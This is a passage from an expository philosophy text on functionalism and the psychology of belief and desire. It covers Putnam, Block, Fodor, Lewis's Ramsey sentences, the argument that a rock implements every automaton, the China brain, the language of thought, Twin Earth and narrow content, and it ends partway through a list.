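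Kim and David Lewis also suggested that pain might be one brain state in dogs and another in people. Block thinks this avoids the question of what the two states have in common that makes them both pain. That may not matter to a physiologist who only wants to understand human pain. The identity theory still has defenders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hill (1991) and Polger (2011) among them.

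If Putnam was right, psychologists could hope for laws that hold across species. He thought this was much more reasonable than hoping for such laws in neurophysiology, because we identify psychological states by how animals behave. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for something to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough. All the animals we call thirsty will therefore at least seem to have roughly the same functional organisation.

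But laws that we get in this way come too cheaply. If we refuse to call an animal thirsty unless it looks for water, no animal could ever be a counterexample to the law that thirsty animals look for water. To pass the test of possible failure, a law of thirst has to go beyond what we used to pick out the thirsty animals, for example by predicting how much danger they will risk for a drink. (Paul Churchland's complaint that functionalism could have saved alchemy exploits a similar weakness.)

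### Many beliefs and one Total State

Block and Fodor objected to the simplest kind of machine functionalism, on which each type of psychological state is one state in the organism's best machine table. A probabilistic automaton can be in only one such state at a time, just as the drinks machine is never in State 1 and State 2 at once. But Ana can believe that it will rain, want to stay dry and have a headache all at once. The theory can therefore represent one mental state leading to another, but not two of them acting together. This is a serious defect in a theory of belief and desire, because according to the action principle they produce behaviour together.

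One remedy is to let each Total State stand for everything that Ana believes and wants at a moment, but the table then grows very quickly. Just twenty beliefs that she could hold or lack independently give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Believing that it will rain is then what half of those Total States, 524,288 of them, have in common. Block and Fodor suggest instead that an organism might be several automata running side by side, each in its own state.

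Neither remedy deals with the seemingly unlimited number of things people can believe. Someone can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on for as long as memory and life allow, but a machine table is by definition a finite list. A list also leaves out how beliefs are related. Believing that it is cold is in some way part of believing that it is cold and wet, but one state in a machine table cannot be part of another. Block and Fodor compare beliefs to sentences, which we build from a limited vocabulary by applying rules repeatedly. They conclude that mental states are more like what they call computational states, which include any state we can define in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just proved Fermat's last theorem.

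They also complain that machine tables distinguish too many states. Suppose you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe, and someone else is most likely to say "darn". The two pains have different likely outputs, so by the standards of a machine table they are different types of pain.

A difference in one state also makes other states different. Imagine a second drinks machine that is just like the first, except that in State 2 it keeps the change from a ten-cent coin. Its State 2 therefore differs from the first machine's. Since a five-cent coin takes it from State 1 to that different state, its State 1 must differ too. In general, if two machines can each get from any of their states to any other, they share either all their states or none. By this standard, Ana and Ben could not both believe that it will rain unless they had exactly the same psychology, and psychologists could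 not generalise about the two of them.

Putnam's hypothesis about pain avoids some of this because it does not identify pain with any one Total State, and its preference function and inductive logic are features of the whole table. But Block and Fodor point out that calling a mental state some property or other of a machine table is a much weaker claim than calling it a state in the table. They think we have to look for psychological laws to find out which properties matter. Physicists classify particles by charge rather than by distance from the North Pole because there are fundamental laws about charge and none about that distance.

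A functionalist could give up machine tables and remain a functionalist. As Piccinini notes, Putnam's arguments about octopuses and paralysed animals show at most that mental states are functional states, not that a machine table describes the functions.

### Does a rock have a psychology?

Putnam remarked in 1967 that the first part of his hypothesis was empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. He did not think this mattered, since the second part requires a particular kind of Description. Piccinini objects that everything is a probabilistic automaton only in an uninteresting sense. A computer can approximately simulate almost anything, including a hurricane, but that doesn't mean the hurricane computes anything.

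By 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism. In *Representation and Reality* he offered an argument about the meaning of our words and a proof that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti, 2017, *What is a physical realization*). If this is true, a rock has the same functional organisation as Ana, so knowing that she has it teaches us nothing about her mind.

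Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof in detail. It begins with an automaton that has no inputs and simply alternates between two states, A and B. To show that a rock realizes this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07, Putnam reasons as follows:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
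2. Let *s*₁ be the collection of all the physical states that it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. By step 1, these collections do not overlap.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. The rock then goes through the sequence *a b a b a b a*, just as the automaton goes through A B A B A B A.
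5. Given everything that acts on the rock during those seven minutes, the laws of nature determine each change, so being in *a* causes it to go into *b*.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock doesn't take coins or dispense drinks. He argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs realizes every automaton that has them, whatever is going on inside, which would make functionalism no better than behaviourism.

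Chalmers replies that a machine table also covers what *would* happen in other circumstances. If the drinks machine is in State 1, a ten-cent coin would produce a drink, even if nobody ever puts one in. Nothing guarantees that the rock would follow its table in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a physical state outside *s*₄ and everything else on the list. Step 5 avoids this problem only by assuming that we already know what will act on the rock in the following minutes. And if an automaton has states that never come up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

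Block's encyclopaedia entry *What is functionalism?* (1996) makes the same point with a bucket of water. If we shout "one" at the bucket twice, we can pair its physical state after each shout with a state of a machine that tracks whether the number of ones is odd or even. But this does not make the bucket such a machine, because it would also have to enter the right state if we shouted "zero" instead.

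Belief-desire psychology needs this requirement anyway, if it is to treat Ana's belief as a cause of what she does.

The requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose that a rock contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens, and a dial, such as a mark on its surface, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can match the states the automaton actually goes through with successive clock states at the present dial setting, and match any remaining states with clock states at other settings. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never take place. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. If we add a memory that records all its inputs, the system implements every automaton with the right inputs and outputs. Functionalism would then imply that two people who behaved in the same way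 had the same mental states, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs.

Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata's states, which have no parts. He proposes combinatorial state automata instead, in which each state combines values for several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and every combination of values must lead to the right changes.

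For example, one component of a drinks machine might register the customer's credit and another whether any drinks are left. To implement this table, a machine must have one part for credit and another for stock, and it must respond correctly if someone removes the last drink while the credit is five cents. A rock with a clock and a dial has no parts that work together like this. An automaton with twenty components could also have twenty beliefs at once without needing a million separate entries, but this still doesn't explain how one belief can be part of another.

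Chalmers admits that the new definition is not perfect. A system in which every component kept a record of all the others could still implement an automaton by trickery. But with three components, it would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. The definition may also be too strict, since a computer can move the same item of data from one part of its memory to another. It still rules out rocks, which is enough to answer the original proof.

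In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a finite time every open system implements the sequence of states that an automaton actually goes through in a run. Even if this is true, it poses little threat to a psychology of belief, which is about what Ana would have done as well as what she did.

A harder problem is that one system can implement several complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts this, and is willing to say that a single physical system could have two minds. Oron Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, and in *Computation, implementation, cognition* he asks whether any other account of implementation can avoid them. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* he argues that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states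 represent things, whereas the states of a rock do not. If he is right, a functionalist cannot explain what Ana's beliefs are about just by saying what her brain computes, because we would need to know what her brain states represent before we could say what it computes.

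## Can belief and desire be defined by their role in common-sense psychology?

Putnam left it to psychologists to discover the organisation that makes a creature capable of pain or belief. The American philosopher David Lewis thought the roles of belief and desire were already common knowledge. On his view, anyone who can follow what Ben says about Ana knows what a belief does, and neuroscientists only have to find the state that plays that role.

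### A story with three unknowns

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains his method with a story in which a detective reconstructs a murder for the guests at a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow him because he tells them what each of the three did. He could also have begun "There are three people such that...". If the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

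Lewis treats "belief" and "desire" like the detective's names:

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another. A platitude is something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows.
2. Join them into one long sentence, and replace each mental term with a variable.
3. Assert that something fills the roles. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.
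4. Define each mental term as the name of whatever fills its role, and leave neuroscientists to find out what that is.

Nobody introduced the word "belief" in this way, and Lewis calls the idea that somebody did a myth. His working hypothesis is that our words mean what they would mean if the myth were true. The only evidence he offers is that the platitudes sound true by definition, which his account would explain.

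### Ana with two unknowns

Here is a theory of Ana with three platitudes:

1. Dark clouds cause her to believe that it will rain.
2. A soaking causes her to want to stay dry.
3. That belief and that desire together cause her to take her umbrella.

Replacing the belief with *x* and the desire with *y* gives the Ramsey sentence:

∃*x* ∃*y* (dark clouds cause *x*, and a soaking causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together cause Ana to take her umbrella)

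The symbols at the front mean "there is an *x* and there is a *y* such that". No mental term is left. Ana's belief that it will rain is then defined as the *x* in the only pair of states that fits this description, and her desire to stay dry as the *y*.

Suppose neuroscientists find that dark clouds put Ana's brain into state N₁, that a soaking leaves it in state N₂, that the two together send her hand to the umbrella, and that no other pair of states fits. It follows that:

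- Ana's belief that it will rain = the *x* in that pair (by definition).
- N₁ = the *x* in that pair (by neuroscience).
- Therefore, Ana's belief that it will rain = N₁.

By the same reasoning, her desire to stay dry is N₂. Lewis argues that scientists would have no choice but to identify mental states with brain states, since the identity follows from the definition and the discovery. Other philosophers had supposed that scientists would choose to identify them because this made the theory simpler.

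However, more than one pair of states would fit a theory this small. Dark clouds also cause activity in Ana's retina, which helps cause her to take the umbrella, so her retinal activity and N₂ fit the description too. In 1972 Lewis was inclined to say that if two sets of states fit, the mental terms name nothing. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he thought it might be better to call the terms ambiguous. In Ana's case we can avoid the problem by adding platitudes that her retinal activity does not fit. She will also believe that it will rain if she hears a forecast with her eyes shut, and she will go on believing it after she turns away from the window.

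A full theory could not have a separate variable for each of the countless things people can believe, so Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions. One variable can then stand for believing and another for wanting, and the theory can include the action principle with its *p* and *q* unchanged.

### When the platitudes are wrong

Suppose Y went up to the attic at 11:37, but the detective said 11:17. Strictly speaking, the detective's story is true of nobody, but the guests would not conclude that Y doesn't exist. Lewis says the names refer to whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough.

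He builds this tolerance into the definition by requiring only that most of the platitudes be true. Suppose there are ten, and a pair of states must satisfy at least eight. There are 45 ways to choose eight platitudes from ten, and the pair needs to satisfy all eight in only one of these sets. Each platitude is missing from nine of the 45 sets, so no single platitude is true by definition. If psychologists discovered that soakings have no effect on what Ana wants, she would still have desires.

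If no pair of states in Ana satisfied more than two or three of the ten, she would have neither the belief nor the desire. Lewis accepts this. He holds that, as a matter of meaning, either mental states do not exist or most of the platitudes about them are true. To show that there are no beliefs, Churchland needs this premise and a second one, that most of the platitudes are false. Lewis thought the second absurd. In a passage quoted by Leiter Reports (2024), a philosophy blog, he imagines a proof that it is "a wide-open scientific question whether anyone has ever believed anything", and he thinks it far more likely that the proof contains a mistake than that its conclusion is true.

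Lewis's confidence rests on the record of everyday psychology, which he credits to thousands of years of people closely observing one another. But as Dennett's cooks show, success in a practice does not guarantee that the beliefs behind it are true. There is also no sharp line between a theory close enough to the truth for its terms to refer and one too far off. Lewis suspects that there is no fact about whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from the phlogiston theory, referred to oxygen or to nothing.

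Lewis also came to doubt that collecting platitudes would be enough. In 1994 he compared our knowledge of folk psychology to our knowledge of grammar: we can tell which explanations conform to its principles, but we can't state the principles systematically. Stich and Ravenscroft suggest that a follower of Lewis might therefore let the theory represented inside our heads, rather than the platitudes, fix what "belief" refers to. If simulation theory is right, though, we have no such internal theory, and the definition would have to go back to the platitudes.

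### Does a belief defined by its effects explain them?

If Ana's belief is by definition something that makes her take her umbrella, Ben's explanation that she took it because of her belief may seem empty. It might look no better than the explanation given by the doctor Molière made fun of, who said that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue".

Lewis replies that the state that fills the role causes the behaviour, and "the necessity is verbal". N₁ is a state of Ana's brain, and whether it moves her hand doesn't depend on how we define belief. If her brain had been wired differently, she could have been in N₁ and walked past the umbrella, but N₁ might then not have deserved to be called a belief that it will rain. This extends Davidson's reply to Melden from single events to kinds of state.

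Ben's explanation could also have been false. Taking the umbrella is only one of the many effects in the belief's role, and none of them is essential, so Ana could have had the belief but taken the umbrella purely because her sister wanted it back. When Ben cites her belief, he tells us that she took the umbrella because of a state that a forecast could also have produced and that would have led her to bring in the washing.

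The definition also offers an answer to Hempel, who wanted a law in every explanation. Ben mentions only particular facts about Ana, but Lewis argues that these facts imply the laws. Ana cannot have a belief unless something fills the role of belief, and only a state with the right lawful connections to behaviour can fill it. Ben's full explanation is that two states fit the platitudes and Ana is in both. The platitudes describe only what people tend to do, so Davidson, who ruled out strict laws, could accept them.

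A harder problem arises if a Martian's belief that it will rain is a different physical state from Ana's. The two then share the property of being in *some* state that fills the role, but Lewis denies that this property causes anything. He thinks that would be like saying meat cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. He therefore identifies the belief with N₁ in humans and with some other state in Martians. This keeps beliefs as causes, but it is awkward for a psychology whose laws are supposed to cover both species, because the property Ana and the Martian share does not cause the behavior of either.

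The difference may sometimes be only apparent. Lewis imagines two calculators of the same design, each with a switch that selects the register for carrying numbers. If the switches are set differently, the machines carry in different registers, but each still uses the register its switch selects. Ana's and Ben's brains may share a description like this even if the activity is in different places.

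### Block's dilemma

A motorised arm beside Ana's front door could satisfy the three-platitude theory. A light sensor turns on one switch when clouds darken the sky, and a damp sensor turns on another after a soaking. When both switches are on, the arm picks up an umbrella, but nobody would say the arm believes anything. Lewis can answer that the real theory is far longer and that the arm satisfies almost none of it.

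Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) describes a system that would satisfy such a definition however long the theory was. Suppose the government of China agrees to run a human mind for an hour. A billion people each get a two-way radio, and satellites display a letter, visible to everyone, that shows the system's current state. Each person's task is simple. When a certain letter is showing and a certain signal arrives, they send a signal to an artificial body and change the letter. Together they carry out a machine table that describes a person, Ana. The system is in the same state as Ana and would respond as she would to any input, but Block doubts that it has a mind, and especially that it feels anything.

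Block argues that having people for parts doesn't disqualify a system from having a mind, so Putnam's rule against swarms of bees is not a good reason to exclude the nation. He imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and make the ships behave just like the real particles. A traveller who ate food made of this matter for years would come to consist mostly of spaceships. Her neurons would work as before, so she would presumably still think and feel.

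Block's doubt is much stronger for feeling than for belief. It seems possible for two people to be functionally alike even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. Block finds no parallel for belief. Suppose Ana believes it will rain and the buses won't run, while Ben believes the buses will run and it won't rain. This difference would show in some situation, such as when Ana sets out on foot with an umbrella and Ben waits at the bus stop without one. If weather forecasts produce a state in the nation that leads its body to take an umbrella, it is hard to say what else the nation would need in order to believe that it will rain.

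Desire is less clear, because part of wanting to stay dry may be minding how wet socks feel. Patients who have had a frontal lobotomy typically report that they still have pains but the pains no longer bother them. Block takes this to suggest that pain combines a feeling with a functional state. If some desires are similar, a definition by role captures only part of them. Lewis would reject this division. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) he argues that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels.

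One could avoid counting too many systems as having minds by taking the definitions from scientific psychology instead of common sense. Block calls this psychofunctionalism. The method is the same, but the theory includes whatever psychologists discover about memory, attention and inference, most of which the platitudes leave out. The arm by the door doesn't meet these definitions, and neither does a nation that copies only what everyone knows about Ana. Scientists can also revise the definitions as they learn more, whereas on Lewis's definition a psychology that rejected most of the platitudes would no longer be about belief.

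But this version counts too few systems as having beliefs. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, watch our films and read our philosophy journals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours. For instance, they might rely on a huge memory where we rely on computation, or reason from many axioms and few rules where we do the reverse. If a definition of belief drawn from human psychology is right, the Martians have no beliefs. Block calls this chauvinism. A psychology of all creatures with minds would avoid it, but somebody would first have to decide which creatures to include, perhaps using the common-sense definition.

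The Martian example also weakens the nation as a counterexample. Block is sure that the Martians think, although they share only the common-sense roles with us, and a nation that copied only those roles would share just as much. He treats the two differently because someone built the nation to imitate us. If its imitation of us is our only reason for crediting it with a mind, he argues, differences in its inner workings are grounds for doubt. This is a sensible rule about evidence, but it doesn't show that belief is anything more than the role, so Lewis can accept that the nation has beliefs.

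Lewis still has to say what counts as behaviour. If he defines it by movements of arms and legs, he excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes. If he defines it only as "output 1" and "output 2", Block points out, a rich enough hobbyist could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until it had the same organisation as a person. Lewis suggests describing a movement by what it would achieve in suitable surroundings. A kick, for example, is a movement that would send a ball to a teammate if a ball and a teammate were there. This covers aliens of almost any shape, though a kick still requires some sort of foot. It is less clear how it would cover Block's burn victim, who can communicate only by thinking exciting and dull thoughts while a machine turns her brain waves into Morse code.

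## Can laws about what people believe be carried out by a computing brain?

Lewis defined belief and desire by what they do, and left neuroscientists to find out how a brain does it. Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner code with its own words and grammar, which he called the language of thought in his 1975 book of that title, and that the brain is a computer working on sentences of this code. On his view, Ana believes that it will rain if she has an inner sentence that means it will rain and plays the causal role of a belief. Representationalism is the more general view that believing or wanting something requires an internal representation with the right causal role. Fodor adds that the representation is like a sentence.

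He also held that the brain carries out the laws of psychology, including the action principle, by computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a commitment to real inner causes like these "heavy-duty".

Fodor's 1980 paper "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology", reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, relates his proposal to the two parts of a propositional attitude. The inner sentence supplies the content, and Ana's relation to the sentence supplies the attitude. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. If the sentence that means "I will stay dry" is in Ana's desire box, she wants to stay dry, and if it is in her belief box, she believes she will. The boxes stand for causal roles and need not be places in the brain.

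### How a blind process can respect meaning

A computer doesn't respond to what its symbols mean, and Fodor accepts that the brain doesn't either. His "formality condition" is that mental processes respond only to the form of inner sentences, roughly their shapes, and never to their meaning or truth. This seems to be a problem for belief-desire psychology, which explains Ana's behaviour by what her beliefs are about. Fodor's answer, drawn from logic, is that with the right rules, a process that responds only to shape will still do what the meanings make reasonable.

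Suppose that Ana's desire box contains DRY, and her belief box contains:

RAIN → (UMBRELLA BRINGS DRY)

This means that if it rains, taking the umbrella will keep her dry. The English words are there for the reader's benefit, and the brain could use any marks it can tell apart. Suppose also that the brain follows two rules:

- Rule A: if the belief box contains a sentence, and also contains that sentence followed by an arrow and a second sentence, copy the second sentence into the belief box.
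- Rule B: if the desire box contains a sentence, and the belief box contains a movement followed by BRINGS and that same sentence, make the movement.

One morning Ana looks out of the window, and the following happens:

1. Dark clouds cause her visual system to put RAIN in the belief box.
2. The brain compares RAIN with whatever is to the left of the arrow, and the shapes match.
3. By Rule A, it copies UMBRELLA BRINGS DRY into the belief box.
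4. It compares the mark after BRINGS with the mark in the desire box, and these match too.
5. By Rule B, it starts the movement UMBRELLA, and Ana reaches for the umbrella.

After the first step, nothing in Ana's head had to detect rain or know that RAIN had anything to do with it. Rule A is still reliable because logicians use the arrow so that a sentence *X* → *Y* is false whenever *X* is true and *Y* is false. So if both sentences that go into Rule A are true, the one that comes out is true as well, whatever *X* and *Y* mean. Even if RAIN meant that the bakery was shut, Rule A would never lead from truths to a falsehood.

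Rule B is the action principle without its escape clause. Under this rule, Ana would act on all her desires at once, so a real brain would also need to weigh desires against each other, as Putnam's automaton does with its scores.

This gives Fodor at least part of an answer to Davidson's question of how a belief and a desire cause an action "in the right way". In Ana's case, the right way is a computation in which rules like A and B produce the movement from the forms of the two sentences. The climber has the same kind of sentences in his boxes, but he lets go of the rope because the thought frightens him and his hands shake, not because a rule like B produced the movement.

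The form of a thought can also explain behaviour that ordinary talk about its content leaves out. In an example from Fodor, John wants to meet a girl who he thinks is in Latvia, not realising that she lives next door. He therefore wants to meet the girl next door, but he won't knock on her door as we would normally expect. His brain has two descriptions of the same person, and because they differ in form, they can have different effects.

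The formality condition rules some familiar states out of psychology. Nobody can know something false, so whether Ana knows that it will rain depends partly on the weather. On Fodor's view, a psychologist can study her believing it but not her knowing it. The condition also rules out a psychology of seeing, since people can't see what isn't there.

### Why the code should be like a language

Rule A works because the brain can find RAIN inside a longer sentence. States in a machine table have no such parts, as Block and Fodor had complained. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists productivity and systematicity among the main arguments for an inner language, and both depend on parts.

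Productivity is the ability to think an unlimited number of new thoughts. A code with ten names and ten verbs such as "misses" has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 simple sentences. Adding AND, which can join any two of them, gives another million, yet the brain still has to store only 21 symbols. To the objection that people die after a finite number of thoughts, Fodor replies that memory and lifespan set this limit rather than the code, just as a pocket calculator follows rules that would apply to numbers too long for its display.

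In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn put more weight on systematicity, which doesn't require an infinite mind. Anyone who can think that Ana misses Ben can also think that Ben misses Ana. If each thought were a single unstructured state, this would be a coincidence, and we would expect to meet people who could think one but not the other, much as a tourist with a phrasebook can ask where the station is but can't ask anything else about it. If both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order, the abilities come together. (Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against neural networks without sentence-like symbols.)

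The argument shows that thoughts have parts we can rearrange, but not that thoughts are sentences. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that maps have such parts too. Someone who can draw a map with the café north of the river can also draw one with the river north of the café. But maps are much worse than sentences at expressing "if", "or" and "not", and Ana's inference needed an "if".

### Rivers, umbrellas and escape clauses

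Even if Ana's brain follows rules like these, the laws about her beliefs and desires will have exceptions. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor argued that this is normal. Geologists hold that a meandering river erodes its outer bank, but it won't if it dries up or if somebody lines the bank with concrete. Nobody can list every exception in advance, and some, such as a decision to line the bank, can't be described in the vocabulary of geology, but we still treat the generalisation as informative. Fodor thought that every science except basic physics, which he called the special sciences, has ceteris paribus laws of this kind, meaning laws that hold only when other things are equal.

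He also explained the exceptions. The laws of a special science hold because simpler mechanisms carry them out, which can break down or be interrupted. If Ana faints after step 3, she won't reach for the umbrella, and a doctor can say why. The exceptions have to be described in another vocabulary, as in Davidson's example of the weather.

Stephen Schiffer objected in 1991 that a law qualified by "other things equal" may have no definite content if the qualification isn't spelled out. If "other things equal" means "unless she doesn't", the action principle is trivial. If it stands for some definite condition, we should be able to say what sort of condition that is. It can't be a psychological one, because fainting fits and strokes can also stop someone from acting, and they aren't beliefs or desires. If Putnam was right about multiple realizability, what has to go right in Ana's brain differs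 from what has to go right in a Martian's, so it can't be a single neural condition either.

Fodor replied in the same year that no single condition is necessary. Suppose Ana's belief is brain state N₁ and her desire is N₂. There only needs to be some further condition that guarantees she takes the umbrella when combined with N₁ and N₂, but not by itself. The condition for the Martian may be quite different. Because the condition can't be enough by itself, nobody can choose "she takes the umbrella" as the condition.

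This explains what could make a hedged law true, but it doesn't help Ben tell a good excuse from a bad one. In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey made the more practical suggestion that a hedged law is not empty if every failure has an explanation that also explains something else. If Ben says that Ana left her umbrella behind because she had sprained her wrist, the sprain should also explain why she opened the door with her other hand. If he says that she must not have minded getting wet, and nothing else supports this, he is protecting his theory.

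Their condition is too weak to pick out laws. John Earman and John Roberts pointed out in 1999 that it would allow "other things equal, spheres conduct electricity", because whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its material explains the failure and much else. But an experiment can distinguish this case from Ana's. A copper ball still conducts if someone hammers it into a cube, whereas Ana leaves her umbrella behind if she stops believing that it will rain. I think this answers the charge that the "other things equal" clause makes the action principle empty, though it doesn't make the principle's predictions precise.

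### Water on Twin Earth

The five steps in Ana's head would have gone the same way whatever RAIN meant, so they can't give RAIN its meaning. Fodor illustrates the point with a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1971, which moved imaginary blocks on request and answered questions about them in English. Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, and Fodor calls the result "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Fodor supposed that people's inner sentences get their content from how those people are causally connected to the world.

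Putnam had published a famous argument for a similar conclusion in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. The year is 1750, and no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Ana has a double on Twin Earth, with the same inner sentences in the same boxes. (Human bodies are mostly water, so Ana and her double can't be exact duplicates, but this doesn't affect the argument.) When Ana thinks "water is wet", she is thinking about H₂O, and her double is thinking about XYZ. If someone secretly brought the double to Earth, and she looked at a glass of H₂O and thought "that's water", she would be wrong. So what is in their heads doesn't determine what they mean.

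In 1979 Tyler Burge extended Putnam's kind of argument from the meanings of words to beliefs. In his example, a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so his belief is false. If his community had used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well, the same man, with the same things going on inside him, would have had a true belief about a different ailment.

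This is awkward for anyone who wants content to explain behaviour. Ana and her double both go to the tap when they are thirsty, and the difference between H₂O and XYZ does not affect how their brains move them there. Fodor's 1980 paper gives a more everyday example. Sam and Misha each believe that they themselves are ill. Sam may be right and Misha wrong, so in one sense they believe different things. But they respond in the same way, and a psychologist will want to give the same explanation for both.

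Fodor's solution in 1980 was to classify beliefs both by their form, to explain behaviour, and by their relations to the world, to say what they are about. He doubted that the second classification would ever yield a science, since a psychologist who wanted laws about thoughts of water would have to wait for a chemist to say what water is. He concluded that computational psychology was very probably "the only one that we are going to get".

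### Should psychology drop content?

Stephen Stich thought that psychologists should stop talking about content. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he imagines replacing a person with an exact physical replica. If this happened to Ana overnight, the replica would get up and do whatever Ana would have done, although it has never met her sister and so has no real memories of her. Stich concludes that psychologists explaining behaviour should ignore anything Ana and her replica don't share. Content depends partly on history and surroundings, so he thinks they should ignore it too. He proposes a "syntactic theory of the mind", in which the laws concern only the forms of inner sentences and their causal relations.

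Stich had another argument, about an elderly woman he calls Mrs T. When she was young, she learned that an assassin had killed President McKinley. She is now losing her memory, and although she still says so when someone asks, she can't say whether McKinley is dead or what an assassin is. There seems to be no good answer to whether she believes that an assassin killed McKinley. Stich thinks this is because we attribute content by comparing people with ourselves, and the comparison doesn't work well for people very unlike us, including small children and people with brain damage. A syntactic theorist can report that the old sentence is still in her belief box but has lost its connections to other sentences.

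Mrs T is a real difficulty for content, but a psychology of pure form would have trouble with ordinary people. Ben's inner symbol for rain may differ in shape from Ana's. If it does, no law about the shape RAIN covers them both, although they both take umbrellas when they expect rain. Stich could match their symbols by causal role, but then he faces the problem Block and Fodor found in machine tables, where any difference in one state spreads to the rest. A syntactic theory also can't explain why Ana usually stays dry. She does so because RAIN tends to appear in her belief box when it is going to rain, and that explanation depends on how the symbol relates to the weather.

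Fodor therefore looked for a kind of content that Ana shares with her double. In *Psychosemantics* he called it narrow content, as opposed to the broad content that differs between them. The word "I" shows how it works. Sam and Misha use it to refer to different people, but they follow one rule, that "I" refers to whoever is thinking. Similarly, the narrow content of a belief is a function *f* that takes a setting and gives a broad content. For the belief that Ana expresses as "water is wet":

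- *f*(Earth) = a belief that is true if H₂O is wet.
- *f*(Twin Earth) = a belief that is true if XYZ is wet.

Ana and her double share *f*, and so psychologists can explain what they do in the same way.

It is hard to say what *f* is in any particular case. Any words we use to state a belief have broad content, because we live on Earth, and Fodor admitted that narrow content can't strictly be expressed. It is also unclear what has to stay the same about a symbol from one setting to another. If only its shape does, every symbol would have the same narrow content, because any shape could have meant anything. In one possible setting people use the shape WATER for dogs, and in another they use it for Tuesdays. If the symbol's causal role has to stay the same as well, narrow content depends on all the other beliefs that the symbol interacts with, and people with different beliefs will rarely share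 it.

Fodor gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He now thought psychological laws could use ordinary broad content, because cases like Twin Earth don't occur, or occur so rarely that the escape clause can cover them. In the actual world, people who think about water are nearly always in similar inner states, and those states connect them with H₂O. This is a reasonable way for a scientist to treat Twin Earth, but it is less convincing for Burge's patient, because people often use words they only half understand.

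### Putnam turns the octopus on himself

Putnam abandoned functionalism. *Representation and Reality* (1988) contains his proof about rocks, but his main reason was that people can share a belief without sharing any computational state. He now argued that two people with the same belief can have programs as different as the brains of a hungry octopus and a hungry person.

Suppose that Ana believes it will rain. So do a meteorologist who has been studying pressure charts and a medieval shepherd who thinks that God opens windows in the sky. They count different things as evidence for rain and draw different conclusions from the belief. There may be no interesting computational description that fits all three but no one who expects a dry day. We still say that they all believe it will rain, because that is the most sensible interpretation of them, given their surroundings and how their communities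 use words.

A functionalist might hope to define a more complicated relation that holds between any two states of believing that it will rain. Putnam replied that this would mean writing down, once and for all, everything that makes one interpretation of a person better than another, even when that person's concepts and ways of reasoning are unlike any we have encountered. He saw no prospect of anyone doing this. His position had come close to Davidson's.

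Putnam's argument works against anyone who identifies the content of a belief with its computational role. It is less of a problem for Fodor. On his view, Ana, the meteorologist and the shepherd each have an inner sentence that means that it will rain, and those sentences can mean the same even if the three use them very differently. But he then needs some other account of what gives a symbol its meaning, and the one he proposed was causal. Rain causes the symbol RAIN, but so does a garden sprinkler that splashes Ana's window, and RAIN doesn't mean "rain or sprinklers". Fodor's explanation was that sprinklers cause RAIN only because rain does. If rain stopped causing the symbol, sprinklers would stop causing it too, but rain would still cause it if sprinklers didn't. Philosophers have found many counterexamples to this account, and no rival has won general acceptance.

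### The inner language in the laboratory

By the 2000s many philosophers regarded the language of thought as a relic. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, argue that the evidence for it has in fact grown since 1975. They don't claim that all thought is in an inner language, since they believe in mental images and associations too. Nor do they rest their case on productivity and systematicity. They look for six properties:

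- Separate parts. One can delete PINK from the phrase "pink square" and keep SQUARE, but in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both.
- Parts that stay the same in different roles, as ANA does in "Ana misses Ben" and "Ben misses Ana".
- Predication, in which a predicate such as TALL applies to a subject to make something true or false.
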